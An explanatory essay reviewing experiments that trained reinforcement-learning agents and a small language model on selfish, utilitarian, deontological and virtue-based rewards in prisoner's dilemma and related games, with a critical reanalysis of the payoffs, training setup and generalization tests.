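Before anyone trained a language model on a moral reward, researchers gave prosocial rewards to much smaller learning agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, made an agent's reward a weighted mix of its own payoff and its partner's. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, cut an agent's reward when it earned more than the other players (roughly like guilt) or less than them (roughly like envy). McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how to divide earnings between itself and the rest of the group, which psychologists call social value orientation. All three approaches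 could produce cooperation, but the cooperators did badly with partners who exploited them. Hughes and colleagues called their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because cooperation required the whole group to have the same guilt. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a partner might exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

### Six kinds of agent in three games

In their 2023 experiment, Tennant and colleagues paired agents that had different moral rewards and let both learn at once. Each agent was just a table of eight numbers, an estimate of the long-run reward from each of the two moves in each of the four states. The learning method, tabular Q-learning, revises one of these numbers after every round:

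new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (reward + 0.9 × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

The 0.01 keeps each revision small. The 0.9 is the discount factor, which makes a point in the next round worth 0.9 points now and a point ten rounds away worth about 0.35. All estimates started at zero. The agents moved entirely at random at first, then increasingly chose the move with the highest estimate, and no longer moved at random by the end of 10,000 rounds. Every pairing had 100 separate runs.

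The agents played three games:

| | Both cooperate | Only one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | cooperator 1, defector 4 | 2 each |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 each | cooperator 2, defector 5 | 1 each |
| Stag Hunt | 5 each | cooperator 1, defector 4 | 2 each |

The Volunteer's Dilemma is a form of Chicken. A player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but does better by cooperating with a defector. In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by matching the other's move, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will.

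Besides selfish, utilitarian and deontological agents, there were three based on virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle that locates morality in a person's character. The kindness agent received 5 points whenever it cooperated. The equality agent's reward compared the two players' points:

equality reward = 1 − (difference between the players' points ÷ sum of the players' points)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the equality reward is 1 when both players make the same move and 0.4 when they don't, so mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, if a cooperator facing a defector switches to defecting, the equality reward rises from 0.57 to 1, although both players lose points. Philosophers call this problem the leveling-down objection to egalitarianism.

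The sixth agent's reward combined the two virtues as β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness, with kindness rescaled to a maximum of 1 and β set to 0.5 in the main experiment.

### Who cooperated and who paid

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents had stopped defecting altogether by the end of training, whoever they played. The points in this table follow from the payoffs and the moves that Tennant and colleagues reported:

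| Pairing | Final behavior | Combined points per round | Equality reward | Worse-off player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents | Both cooperate | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Selfish agent with any of those four | Only the selfish agent defects | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Selfish agent with a selfish or equality agent | Both defect | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Replacing one member of a selfish pair with a utilitarian agent raises the combined score from 4 to 5. The utilitarian agent's score falls from 2 to 1, while the selfish agent's rises from 2 to 4.

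The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents all ended up always cooperating, so the utilitarian agent produced no more collective welfare than the others. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish the moral theories by their results.

The deontological agent always cooperates with selfish opponents, which is odd because its rule doesn't penalize defecting against a defector. The way Q-learning updates its estimates suggests an explanation. Under this rule, every reward is either −5 or 0, and cooperating is never penalized, so the best estimate in every state stays at its starting value of zero. After the opponent defects, the estimates for both moves stay at zero, so the algorithm, which picks the move with the higher estimate, faces a tie. If the program had broken ties at random, the agent would have defected against a selfish opponent about half the time. Its constant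 cooperation probably means that the program chose cooperation by default in a tie. Defecting in those states would have earned the agent more game points.

The equality agent was less cooperative. It always ended in mutual defection with a selfish opponent, and did so in half of its runs against another equality agent. It also exploited the other moral agents in 15% to 20% of runs. This lowered its own reward, because defecting against a steady cooperator earns it 0.4, while cooperating would earn 1. At 10,000 rounds, it was producing less equality than the other moral agents were. With longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate fully. Learning was difficult partly because opponents start out moving at random, and against a random opponent both moves earn an average equality reward of 0.7.

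Adding equality to kindness did not protect the mixed agent from exploitation. At equal weights, it earns 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting. Under the formula, defecting becomes the better reply to a steady defector once β, the weight on equality, exceeds 0.625. But Tennant and colleagues found that the agent became more defensive only at very high values of β, where it also cooperated less.

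Selfish agents behaved better in the other two games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, they reached mutual cooperation with each other in 21% of runs and with the four reliable cooperators in more than 40%. They exploited those cooperators in most of the remaining runs. In the Stag Hunt, they cooperated with the same four in more than 55% of runs and exploited them in up to 43%. Tennant and colleagues attribute the improvement to the players' motives, since the Volunteer's Dilemma removes the fear of being the only cooperator and the Stag Hunt removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator.

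That can't be the whole explanation. In the Stag Hunt, a selfish agent earns 4 points by defecting on a steady cooperator and would earn 5 by cooperating, so 43% is a high rate of self-defeating behavior. Early random play may again be the cause. Against a random opponent, both moves average 3 points in the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma, so which habit forms first could be a matter of luck. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a random opponent averages 3 points and cooperating only 2, which pushes every selfish agent toward defection from the start.

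Tennant and colleagues write that agents achieved a lower collective return in the Stag Hunt than in the other games, but this is wrong on the published payoffs. Two cooperators earn a combined 10 points a round in the Stag Hunt, compared with 8 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 6 in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When agents choose their partners

An agent in a fixed pair can't leave a partner that defects. In their 2024 experiment, Tennant and colleagues let 16 agents choose whom to play. This seemed likely to encourage cooperation, because partner choice had done so in an earlier study of purely selfish populations. Agents in that study wanted cooperative partners, so they benefited from looking cooperative themselves.

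The population experiment left out the mixed agent and gave each of the other four moral types an antisocial counterpart. These were the anti-utilitarian agent, the malicious deontological agent, an agent rewarded for unequal payoffs and an agent rewarded for defecting on anyone. Adding the selfish type made nine types. There were also nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one of every other. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' latest moves, picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs later used for the language model. Small neural networks replaced the tables. Each agent had one network for choosing partners and another for choosing moves, and both learned from the same reward.

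Populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority cooperated most, at about 70% by the end of training. Populations with a deontological majority cooperated 60% of the time, even though the deontological agents themselves learned to cooperate almost always, and did so faster than the utilitarian agents. The overall rate was lower because the deontological agents tended to choose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which repeatedly defected on them.

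Tennant and colleagues trace this to the reward. An agent that loses points only for defecting on a cooperator is safest with partners who never cooperate. This mattered even to agents that had learned to cooperate, partly because all agents chose their move at random 5% of the time and so sometimes defected by accident. An accidental defection reduced a deontological agent's reward by 5 points, but only if its partner had last cooperated. The reward did not include the game points that the agent lost to partners who defected.

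Several antisocial types also learned to seek out the deontological agents, which never punished or avoided them. The deontological agents had the lowest game scores of any type but often earned high moral rewards, especially when they were in the majority. Tennant and colleagues conclude that introducing them "risks promoting anti-social actors and inequality in a population". The evidence supports this conclusion when this rule is combined with a free choice of partners. A norm that also penalized agents for seeking out defectors would remove the incentive to do so, but they did not test one.

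Selfish agents mostly defected, whichever type of agent was in the majority. A utilitarian majority made them somewhat more cooperative early on, but their cooperation rate had fallen to 10% by the second half of training. The exception was the population with an equality majority, where selfish agents cooperated nearly 40% of the time. The equality agents there also cooperated about 40% of the time, and Tennant and colleagues infer that this led the selfish agents to cooperate. That is plausible, because an equality agent gets more reward by matching its partner's move, while a utilitarian or kindness agent cooperates even with defectors and so gives them no reason to change. But the experiment didn't isolate the cause. The equality-majority population as a whole, however, cooperated less than those with any other prosocial majority, and it reached equal outcomes through mutual defection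 as often as through mutual cooperation.

Partner choice did little to discipline selfish agents when they were the majority, because many other types picked them about as often as they picked other agents. A kindness agent, for instance, earns the same reward from any partner, so it has no reason to avoid a defector.

McKee and colleagues had already found that a population can do well in total while most of its members do badly. They trained populations of 30 agents to play in groups of five, including in a game where overharvesting permanently destroys patches of apples. All-altruist populations collected an average of 1,553 points, compared with 588 for selfish populations. But on an equality scale from 0 to 1, the altruists scored 0.29 and the selfish agents 0.90. Most altruists held back so that others could eat, and a few took nearly everything. The median return was 27.8 in populations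 with varied preferences, compared with 15.8 in uniform populations.

### Learning from later rounds

The agents in the 2023 experiment could learn from the consequences of their moves because their state included their own last move and Q-learning adds the value of the next state to the current reward. If an opponent retaliates, the state that follows a defection becomes less valuable, and the agent's estimate of the value of defecting falls.

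Tennant and colleagues ran all six agent types against tit-for-tat and the three simpler fixed opponents. With their payoffs and discount factor, a selfish player facing tit-for-tat earns 30 discounted points by always cooperating, 22 by always defecting, and about 26 by alternating. Cooperation is the best choice at any discount factor above 0.5.

Pairs of selfish learners always ended up defecting on each other, even when they could look ahead. Cooperating benefits an agent in later rounds only if its opponent responds to it, and an opponent that is still moving at random does not. By the time both agents rely on what they have learned, each has learned to defect, and neither gains by cooperating alone. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), however, reports that a population of purely selfish learners can escape constant defection if its members learn at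 different rates.

A high discount factor isn't enough by itself either. The population experiment used 0.99, but an agent choosing its move saw only its partner's latest move, not its own. The next state recorded for each move was the partner's simultaneous move, which could not have been a response to it. The update therefore couldn't directly link a defection to later retaliation. Agents could learn that link only indirectly, for example through their tendency to repeat moves.

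Looking ahead could also change what a utilitarian agent learns. Under the 2023 payoffs, defecting lowers the players' combined score by 1 point in that round. If a single retaliation turned a defector into a lasting cooperator, it would add 9 discounted points to the combined score over later rounds. A Q-learning agent could discover this when playing a suitable opponent, but a one-step learner would learn only from the immediate loss.

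A moral reward can partly make up for this shortsightedness if it comes soon after the act. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt and envy helped their agents partly because the penalty came soon after the selfish act, long before the damage to the group became apparent. When they delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. The utilitarian and deontological rewards also come promptly, so a language model trained one round at a time can still learn to cooperate from them. It would have much more trouble learning to punish a defector to encourage later cooperation.

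## What did a language model learn from each reward?

Tennant and colleagues trained the same small language model on different rewards in the same game, and its behavior followed the reward each time. When rewarded for its own points, the model learned to defect almost every time. When rewarded for the sum of both players' points, it learned to cooperate. Under the rule against betrayal, it almost stopped defecting on opponents who had just cooperated, and it also cooperated more widely than the rule required. The selfish agent's near-constant defection is odd, because it is a poor way to earn points against tit-for-tat.

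### The training runs

All the published results come from Gemma2-2b-it, although Tennant and colleagues also tried GPT2-small, an older and much smaller model. To fit the training onto one graphics processor with at most 40 GB of memory, they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each (4-bit quantization) and trained LoRA matrices of rank 64. The rank limits how complicated a change those matrices can make to a layer. The training program initially multiplied the penalty for drifting from the original model by 0.2, and adjusted this multiplier automatically as training went on.

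Training runs lasted 1,000 episodes whether a model played another learning model or tit-for-tat. Episodes between two learning models had three rounds instead of five, partly to avoid running out of memory, so each model made about 3,000 moves in training, compared with 5,000 against tit-for-tat.

Tennant and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, which are starting values for a program's random choices, and reported the averages. Different sets of results can have the same average. An 80% cooperation rate could come from five agents that each cooperate 80% of the time, or from four that always cooperate and one that never does.

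The researchers also tried other names for the two moves, including A and B, 0 and 1, and random strings of characters. They kept "action1" and "action2" because these names gave the most stable training and the most consistent results across runs. This was reasonable for a first demonstration, but another model or prompt might need separate tuning for the method to work as well.

The model, prompt and settings were the same for every reward, so differences between agents trained against the same opponent should come from the reward formula or from chance.

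### Answers that were not moves

Before training, the model usually failed to give a legal answer to the prompt, so training had to teach it both how to name a move and which move to prefer. Tennant and colleagues excluded about one in six early runs, in which the model never produced a legal answer.

Leaving out the runs in which the model gave only illegal answers probably doesn't favor one reward over another, because illegal answers never trigger the part of the formula that differs between rewards. But the published averages cover only runs in which training got started, so anyone who copies the method may have some runs fail outright.

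Asking a language model to behave morally is much easier than training it to, so Tennant and colleagues wrote two prompts that began with a moral persona. One described "a deontological moral person" who treats others well if they have done the same. The other described a utilitarian who tries to maximize the sum of all players' payoffs. The untrained model still couldn't give legal answers, so the personas had no measurable effect and prompting could not be usefully compared with training.

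The comparison was also flawed because both prompts went on to ask for the highest possible score in points, which contradicts the persona whenever defecting scores more. The researchers could have compared the probabilities that the untrained model assigned to the two legal answers, with and without a persona, even if it was more likely to write something else. That would also have measured how cooperative the model was before training. The experiment shows that different rewards produce different behavior, but it can't show that training on a moral reward works better than giving a moral instruction.

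### Behavior under each reward

Tennant and colleagues describe these outcomes:

| Reward | Against tit-for-tat | Against another learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects nearly 100% of the time | Similar |
| Utilitarian | Reaches mutual cooperation, but more slowly than under the other rewards | Slightly more defection |
| Deontological | Quickly learns to avoid defecting after the opponent cooperates, nearly 100% of the time, and prefers cooperation in general | Similar |

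They also trained an agent on a blend of its own points and the deontological penalty, and retrained selfish agents on moral rewards.

To check that the selfish agent wasn't just favoring the word "action2", the researchers repeated its training with the labels swapped, so that "action2" meant cooperation. The model cooperated slightly more at the start of training than it had with the original labels, but it again ended up defecting nearly all the time. They report no such check for the moral rewards, where it would have been at least as useful, because an agent that always cooperates may have learned only to write "action1".

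The slower learning under the utilitarian reward may come from how the software rescaled the scores. Hugging Face's training library normalizes each score by subtracting a running average and dividing by the running standard deviation. While many answers are still illegal, most of the spread in scores comes from the gap between legal and illegal answers. Under the utilitarian reward, random legal moves would earn an average of 4, which is 10 more than an illegal answer. Cooperating earns only 2 more than defecting, a fifth of that gap. Under the deontological reward, random legal moves would earn an average of −0.75, which is 5.25 more than an illegal answer, and the penalty for betrayal is 3, more than half of that gap. Rescaling would therefore leave a clearer difference between right and wrong moves under the deontological reward.

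This can only be part of the answer. By the same calculation, the selfish reward has the weakest signal of all, a difference of 1 point against a gap of 8, but Tennant and colleagues do not describe the selfish agent as slow to learn.

### Other opponents

When two models learned at the same time, the utilitarian agent defected slightly more than it had against tit-for-tat. Each model made 40% fewer moves in those runs, so a policy that takes longer to learn would be less complete when training stopped.

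The opponent may also have mattered. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, which is in the prompt, so the agent has enough information to predict it. Another learner is harder to predict, and its choice changes the utilitarian reward by 2 points whatever the agent does, which adds noise that the deontological reward doesn't have. However, the opponent's choice changes the selfish reward by 3 points, and the selfish agent still learned much the same behavior in both settings. Because the opponent and the number of moves changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

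Tennant and colleagues also trained the model against opponents that always cooperate, always defect or move at random, and published the results as plots without discussing them. The reward formulas imply that a one-step learner should defect against all three under the selfish reward and cooperate with all three under the utilitarian one. The constant defector would then score 4 points a round against the utilitarian agent, which would score none.

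Under the deontological reward, much depends on how often the opponent's previous move was cooperative, because the rule applies only then. The shares below assume five rounds per episode and a random history before the first, to which tit-for-tat also responds:

| Opponent | Rounds in which the rule applies |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 90% |
| Tit-for-tat, if the agent always cooperates | 80% |
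| Moves at random | 50% |
| Tit-for-tat, if the agent always defects | 20% |
| Always defects | 10% |

Against a constant defector, the rule applies only when the program generates a cooperative move by chance at the start of an episode. In the other 90% of rounds, both legal moves earn zero. Because the rule would explain very little of any general preference for cooperation in these runs, they are the best place to look for one.

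### Why did the deontological agent cooperate more than it had to?

The table-based agents from 2023 also cooperated with defectors under this rule, probably because their program defaulted to cooperation when its two estimates were tied. That can't explain why the language model did so, because it samples its answers from probabilities and has no tie-breaking rule.

Against tit-for-tat, obeying the rule produces a lot of cooperation by itself. Suppose an agent always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates half the time after the opponent defects. Tit-for-tat copies each cooperative move, and the rule then requires the agent to cooperate again. With random starts and five rounds per episode, this agent would cooperate in about 84% of its moves, even though it has no preference for cooperation when the rule leaves it free to choose. A high overall rate is therefore weaker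 evidence of a general preference for cooperation than a high rate after the opponent defects would be. Tennant and colleagues plotted moves after cooperation and after defection separately, but they don't state the rate after defection.

If the agent did favor cooperation after a defection, the most likely cause is that training in one state changed its behavior in another. This need not happen with a table, which stores a separate estimate for each state. A language model uses the same weights for all of them, and the prompts for two states differ by only a few words. Training that makes "action1" more likely after a cooperative move would probably make it more likely after a defection too, and the deontological reward would not counteract this.

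Normalization may have strengthened this effect. As long as the record contains penalties, the running average is below zero, so subtracting it turns a score of zero into a small reward. Both legal moves receive this reward after a defection, so on average it favors neither. But PPO can reinforce only the moves that the model samples, just five per episode. If spillover had already made cooperation more common, chance could make it more common still. PPO's critic should reduce this effect as it learns.

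The original model's tendencies are another possible cause. When both actions earn the same reward, the penalty for drift still favors whatever the model did before training, so an earlier tendency to answer "action1" could have survived. The label swap offers a little evidence against this. Early in selfish training, the model cooperated slightly more when cooperation was called "action2", which suggests that it initially leaned toward "action2", the label for defection in the main experiment.

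Tennant and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. Swapping the labels under the deontological reward would show whether the agent had learned to favor a particular word. In their later tests, which used new labels and a random opponent, the deontological models mostly defected after a defection. That is hard to reconcile with a broad preference for cooperation, unless the preference was tied to the original labels.

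### Defecting against tit-for-tat

Tennant and colleagues write that the selfish agent's policy "forms a classic Nash Equilibrium versus a TFT [tit-for-tat] opponent". But always defecting is the best reply to tit-for-tat only if the agent cares very little about later rounds. Two players who both always defect are in equilibrium, whether the game is played once or repeated.

Cooperating costs the agent 1 point in the current round, and when tit-for-tat copies the move, the agent gains 3 points in the next. If γ (gamma) is the discount factor, each cooperative move changes the agent's own discounted total by

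3γ − 1

This is positive whenever γ is above one third. At exactly one third, the two moves are equally good.

The earlier comparison between always cooperating and always defecting gave the same threshold. This calculation covers all strategies, because the gain from a cooperative move doesn't depend on what either player did before. If the game has no fixed end and γ is above one third, always cooperating beats every other strategy against tit-for-tat, including alternating between the two moves.

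The training episodes lasted only five rounds, but that makes little difference. Cooperation in the last round costs a point and brings nothing back within the episode, which raises the threshold for steady cooperation to beat steady defection from 0.333 to about 0.336. Without discounting, the agent's own points over an episode would be:

| Agent's strategy | If tit-for-tat starts by cooperating | If tit-for-tat starts by defecting | Average per round |
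|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 15 | 12 | 2.7 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 12 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Always defect | 8 | 5 | 1.3 |

An agent could do slightly better by cooperating for four rounds and defecting in the fifth, but the prompt doesn't show which round it is.

Against tit-for-tat, a model that picked legal moves at random would average 2 points a round. The selfish agent, which was trained to collect points, learned to defect every time, which earns about 1.3. An agent that learned from either moral reward to cooperate every time would earn 2.7, more than twice as much as the selfish agent.

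### Was the training one-step?

The most likely explanation is one-step learning, in which the agent never connects a defection to the retaliation that follows. Tennant and colleagues don't say that their training worked this way, but they report no discount factor for later rounds, and their formulas include only the current round's points.

Their software also treats each answer separately. They used version 0.9.4 of TRL, a library for training language models. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, which covers a slightly later version, describes a training function that takes a list of prompts, a list of answers and a single score for each answer. Hugging Face's documentation for a slightly earlier version describes the same format. The format doesn't record that one answer led to the next prompt. After five rounds against tit-for-tat, the function would receive five prompts, five answers and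 five scores, and would process them as if the rounds were unrelated.

The library does have a discount factor, gamma, which is 1 by default. Tennant and colleagues kept the default for every PPO setting they don't mention. The discount factor applies to the tokens within an answer, and a legal answer is only two tokens long. It carries credit from the second token back to the first, but not from one round to another, so a value of 1 doesn't have its usual effect of making an agent value the future as much as the present.

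The inference could be wrong if the training script added later rewards to each score before passing it to the library. Nothing in the published formulas suggests this, and the selfish agent's behavior makes it unlikely. If each score had included the agent's points from the rest of the episode, cooperating would have earned 2 points more than defecting in any of the first four rounds and 1 point less in the fifth, with the agent's other moves unchanged. With those incentives, it would be surprising for the average over five runs to end near 100% defection.

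### How iterated was the game?

If the training was one-step, the model learned from the iterated game as a series of separate decisions, a setup called a contextual bandit. The agent sees a situation, makes a choice and receives a reward, and the learning method ignores any effect of that choice on what happens next.

Repetition still affected the training by supplying the previous moves that the deontological rule refers to and by helping determine which states the agent encountered most often. But it couldn't give the agent a reason to build trust or avoid retaliation, so tit-for-tat could not teach reciprocity in the way Tennant and colleagues had hoped. The deontological agent did learn to return cooperation, but it learned this from the penalty, which would have applied equally against an opponent that moved at random.

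The experiment is better evidence about shortsighted learners than about selfish ones in general. In their conference slides, Tennant and colleagues call mutual defection the most likely equilibrium for learning agents in social dilemmas, and they say moral values and norms play a key role in helping people avoid it. The selfish language model appears to illustrate this problem, but a selfish agent that gave full weight to just one further round would have cooperated with tit-for-tat, and its moves there would have looked the same as a moral agent's.

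The moral agents' results depend less on how far into the future rewards were counted in training, because always cooperating with a tit-for-tat opponent earns the maximum under both moral rewards whether that span is short or long.

A small change to the training program would test this explanation of the selfish agent's defection. The program could score each move by the agent's total points from that round to the end of the episode, instead of its points from that round alone. If one-step learning caused the defection, the agent should then learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat while still defecting against the three opponents that don't respond to its moves. If it still defected against tit-for-tat, the cause would more likely be the small number of training moves or the original model's tendencies.

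## Did the model learn the criterion or only a habit that satisfied it?

In the training game, a model that had learned to raise the players' combined points would behave the same as one that had learned only to cooperate every time. A model trained on the deontological rule could likewise learn only which word to avoid after seeing another word in the prompt. After training, Tennant and colleagues tested what the models had learned by changing the payoffs, action names, table layouts and wording.

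### Four games with different payoffs

Each trained model played the prisoner's dilemma and four other games. These were the payoffs, with the model's own points first:

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the model cooperates | Only the model defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
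| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Defective Coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The Stag Hunt, Bach or Stravinsky and Defective Coordination are coordination games, in which a player does best by matching the other's move. In Defective Coordination, both players do best when they both choose the second action, so "defect" is only a label for that action.

The prompts for the four new games kept the same format and changed only the payoff table. The printed examples still include a sentence from the dilemma saying that the model got 4 points in the last round and its opponent got none, which contradicts the table in all four games. If the prompts used in the tests also included that sentence, the models received inconsistent information.

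Tennant and colleagues scored the models by moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available in a game and the reward the model received. The highest deontological reward is zero, so deontological regret equals the penalties for betraying cooperators. Utilitarian regret is the shortfall in the players' combined points. They normalized it because some games offer larger totals than others.

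The five copies of each model played ten five-round episodes of each game. The opponent moved at random so that the models would face varied previous moves. This also makes some utilitarian regret unavoidable, because reaching the highest total depends on both players' moves and the model can't predict the opponent's. The averages below follow from the payoffs if the opponent cooperates half the time. The last two columns give regret as a share of the highest total in the game.

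| Game | Average total, always cooperating | Average total, always defecting | Regret from always cooperating | Lowest achievable regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 17% | 17% |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 | 88% | 50% |

Always cooperating is the best utilitarian policy against this opponent in the first three games, and in Bach or Stravinsky it does as well as any other policy. A player who can't tell what the opponent will do should cooperate even in Chicken, where the highest total payoff requires one player to defect. Only Defective Coordination can distinguish a model that maximizes the total payoff from one that always cooperates.

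### The utilitarian model kept cooperating

The utilitarian model almost always cooperated in every game, whatever the opponent had just done. In Defective Coordination, this would produce an average of 1 combined point per round, while always defecting would produce 4.

Its regret was lower in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, and higher in the three coordination games, especially Defective Coordination. Constant cooperation would produce the same pattern, so the low regret in Chicken isn't evidence that the training carried over well. The higher regret in the Stag Hunt isn't evidence that it carried over badly either, because a perfect utilitarian would have had just as much.

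Tennant and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure in Defective Coordination. The model may have learned a bias toward cooperation because cooperation was always optimal in training, or it may have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account. The first explanation fits the results much better. A random opponent's previous move doesn't predict its next one, and defecting is the better utilitarian choice in Defective Coordination after either move. A model could therefore choose correctly from the payoffs alone.

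Each model's choices were generally similar across the five games, although the payoffs were very different. A model that maximizes total welfare has to take those payoffs into account. A habit is harder to detect in the selfish model because, against a random opponent, defecting earns a selfish player at least as much as cooperating in every game except Bach or Stravinsky. In that game, cooperating would earn it an average of 1.5 points and defecting would earn it 1.

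### The deontological model kept its rule

The deontological model had very little regret under its own rule in any of the games. It almost never defected after the opponent cooperated, though it mostly defected after the opponent defected. The utilitarian model had about as little regret under this rule, since an agent that always cooperates can't break it. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the rule. The deontological model's different responses to cooperation and defection are better evidence, because a fixed preference for one action could not produce them.

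Even so, changing the payoffs hardly tests this rule, which doesn't refer to them. A model that followed the rule and ignored the payoff table would pass in all five games. In Defective Coordination, passing even counts against the idea that the model learned not to betray people who helped it. If the opponent chose the first action in the last round, the rule forbids the second action, although both players would get 4 points instead of 1 if they both chose it. Choosing it isn't a betrayal, so an agent that had learned not to betray would have no reason to avoid it. The model avoided it anyway, as it would if it had learned a rule about which action may follow which.

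Copying the opponent's last action would be an even simpler habit. The prompt names that action, and a model that repeated the name would obey the rule in every game. It would also defect after a defection, as this model mostly did. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because it would still work if the two action names swapped meanings, and the moral models did worse after such a swap.

### New names and swapped meanings

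The main tests used the action names "action3" and "action4" instead of "action1" and "action2", in case the models had only memorized the names from training. The results were much the same with the original names, so the models had learned more than a preference for a specific string.

But under the new names, the cooperative action still had the lower number and came first in the table's rows and columns. A model could have passed this test by learning to choose the lower-numbered action, or the one at the top of the table, without learning what cooperation is. Tennant and colleagues did randomize the order in which the prompt's sentences mentioned the two actions, which removes one possible cue, but during training the cooperative action always had the lower number and came first in the table.

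Another test kept the original names but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperating and "action1" defecting. The selfish model still answered "action2", as it had learned to do, which made it look very moral. The models trained on moral rewards looked worse. A separate check, which swapped the labels during training, showed that a new selfish model could learn to defect under either name.

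The selfish model had two reasons to answer "action1" here. The table showed that this action now earned more points, and the action had moved to the second row and column, where defection had been in training. The model still favored the name that had meant defection in training. Tennant and colleagues conclude that it had learned the meaning of the two names and "could not reason about them in reverse". But a model that had learned only which word to write, without any meaning, would have behaved the same way.

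### Moving the rows and columns

The researchers also rearranged the payoff table while keeping the new names and their meanings the same. They tried the original order, the columns reversed, the rows reversed, and both reversed. Rearranging the table doesn't change the game, so a model that read the payoffs correctly would have made the same choices with all four tables.

Most models behaved similarly under all four orders, but reversing both rows and columns made a large difference. With both reversed, the selfish model cooperated as often as it had previously defected, and it appeared more cooperative than the utilitarian and deontological models. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate meaning with the order of the two actions in the table.

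Oddly, reversing only the rows or only the columns had little effect. The selfish model may have relied on several cues at once. In the original table, the defecting action had the higher number, the lower row and the right-hand column. Reversing only the rows or only the columns leaves two cues pointing to the same action, while reversing both leaves only the number. A model that followed the majority of the three cues would behave just as the selfish model did. Nobody has tested this, but action names without a natural order would remove the number cue.

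Language models have preferences of this kind even without training on games. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) found that the order in which a prompt lists two actions affects how often a model picks each one. Llama-3-8B, for example, tended to favor an action called A when it came first. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models playing repeated games favored the letter A even when the order changed. Adding a stated belief about the opponent's strategy to the prompt greatly reduced this bias. The models in the moral training experiment had no comparable help, and they had to answer in two tokens, so they couldn't add up the payoffs in writing before choosing.

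### The dilemma in other words

If the model had learned a value, it should also recognize the dilemma when the prompt describes it differently. Tennant and colleagues tried three new descriptions:

| Description | How it presents the choice | What the trained models did |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in sentences | A game with a friend, with the points for each outcome written out | Nearly the same choices as with the table |
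| Sharing a flat | Clean the flat, or wait for a flatmate to do it, with no points | Closer to random, with the moral models leaning toward cleaning and the selfish one toward waiting |
| The game's name | A "repeated Prisoner's Dilemma" with its traditional payoffs | Closer to random, with the same leanings |

The first result shows that the models didn't need the table. It doesn't show that they used the payoffs, because the sentences still described the outcomes of the lower-numbered action first.

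The flat-sharing scenario is the most natural of the three tests, and the models leaned in the right direction. This is some evidence that the training affected more than their response to numbers in a table, though here too the cooperative option had the lower number. The effect on this household chore was weak, even though the same training had almost eliminated betrayal in the original prompt.

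The third description can't measure cooperation, because the printed prompt doesn't specify which action is cooperation and which is defection. Even a player who understood the prisoner's dilemma perfectly would have to guess. If the moral models still chose "action3" more often, they were probably following the order of the numbers.

The original prompt's format had made it impossible to compare moral training with a simple moral instruction. The untrained model gave legal answers more often to the flat-sharing prompt, so adding the instruction there could have shown whether asking the model to be considerate worked as well as training it.

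### Choices with nothing at stake

Three further prompts omitted the payoffs and any description of consequences. The first only told the model to choose "action3" or "action4". The second added that the model was playing a game with another agent, and the third also included the other agent's previous move.

Several models usually didn't answer the bare request with an action. When the prompt mentioned a game, most models named one of the two actions more than 80% of the time, and the deontological model strongly favored the lower-numbered one. When the prompt included a previous move, the deontological and utilitarian models answered "action3" with "action3" more often than chance, while the selfish model tended to answer it with "action4".

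Tennant and colleagues consider whether the values spilled over into games in general or the model "simply learned to choose the first token of the two". They also write that selfish motivation learned in one setting can lead to selfish behavior elsewhere. But nothing in these prompts makes "action4" selfish. It harms nobody, and a model can connect it with defection only through its number or its place in the order. The tests are good evidence that the training affected the models' answers outside the original game, but poor evidence that the models had learned values, since order alone was enough to trigger the trained pattern.

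### Training against the instruction

The training prompt included an instruction to get the highest possible score in points, even when the reward was moral. The moral reward therefore trained the model to follow that instruction less well, at least if "score" meant the model's own points in the current round.

A model could handle this by taking "score" to mean both players' points together, or its own points over many rounds, which cooperation maximizes against tit-for-tat. Or the instruction could lose its influence, so that the model answered out of habit whenever it saw a prompt in this format.

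The Defective Coordination game helps narrow this down for the utilitarian model. Always defecting against a random opponent would have raised the model's average from 0.5 to 2 points a round, and its opponent's by the same amount. Both the utilitarian criterion and every sensible reading of the instruction favored defecting. The model cooperated anyway, so it was following neither the instruction nor the principle behind its reward, and habit is the simplest remaining explanation.

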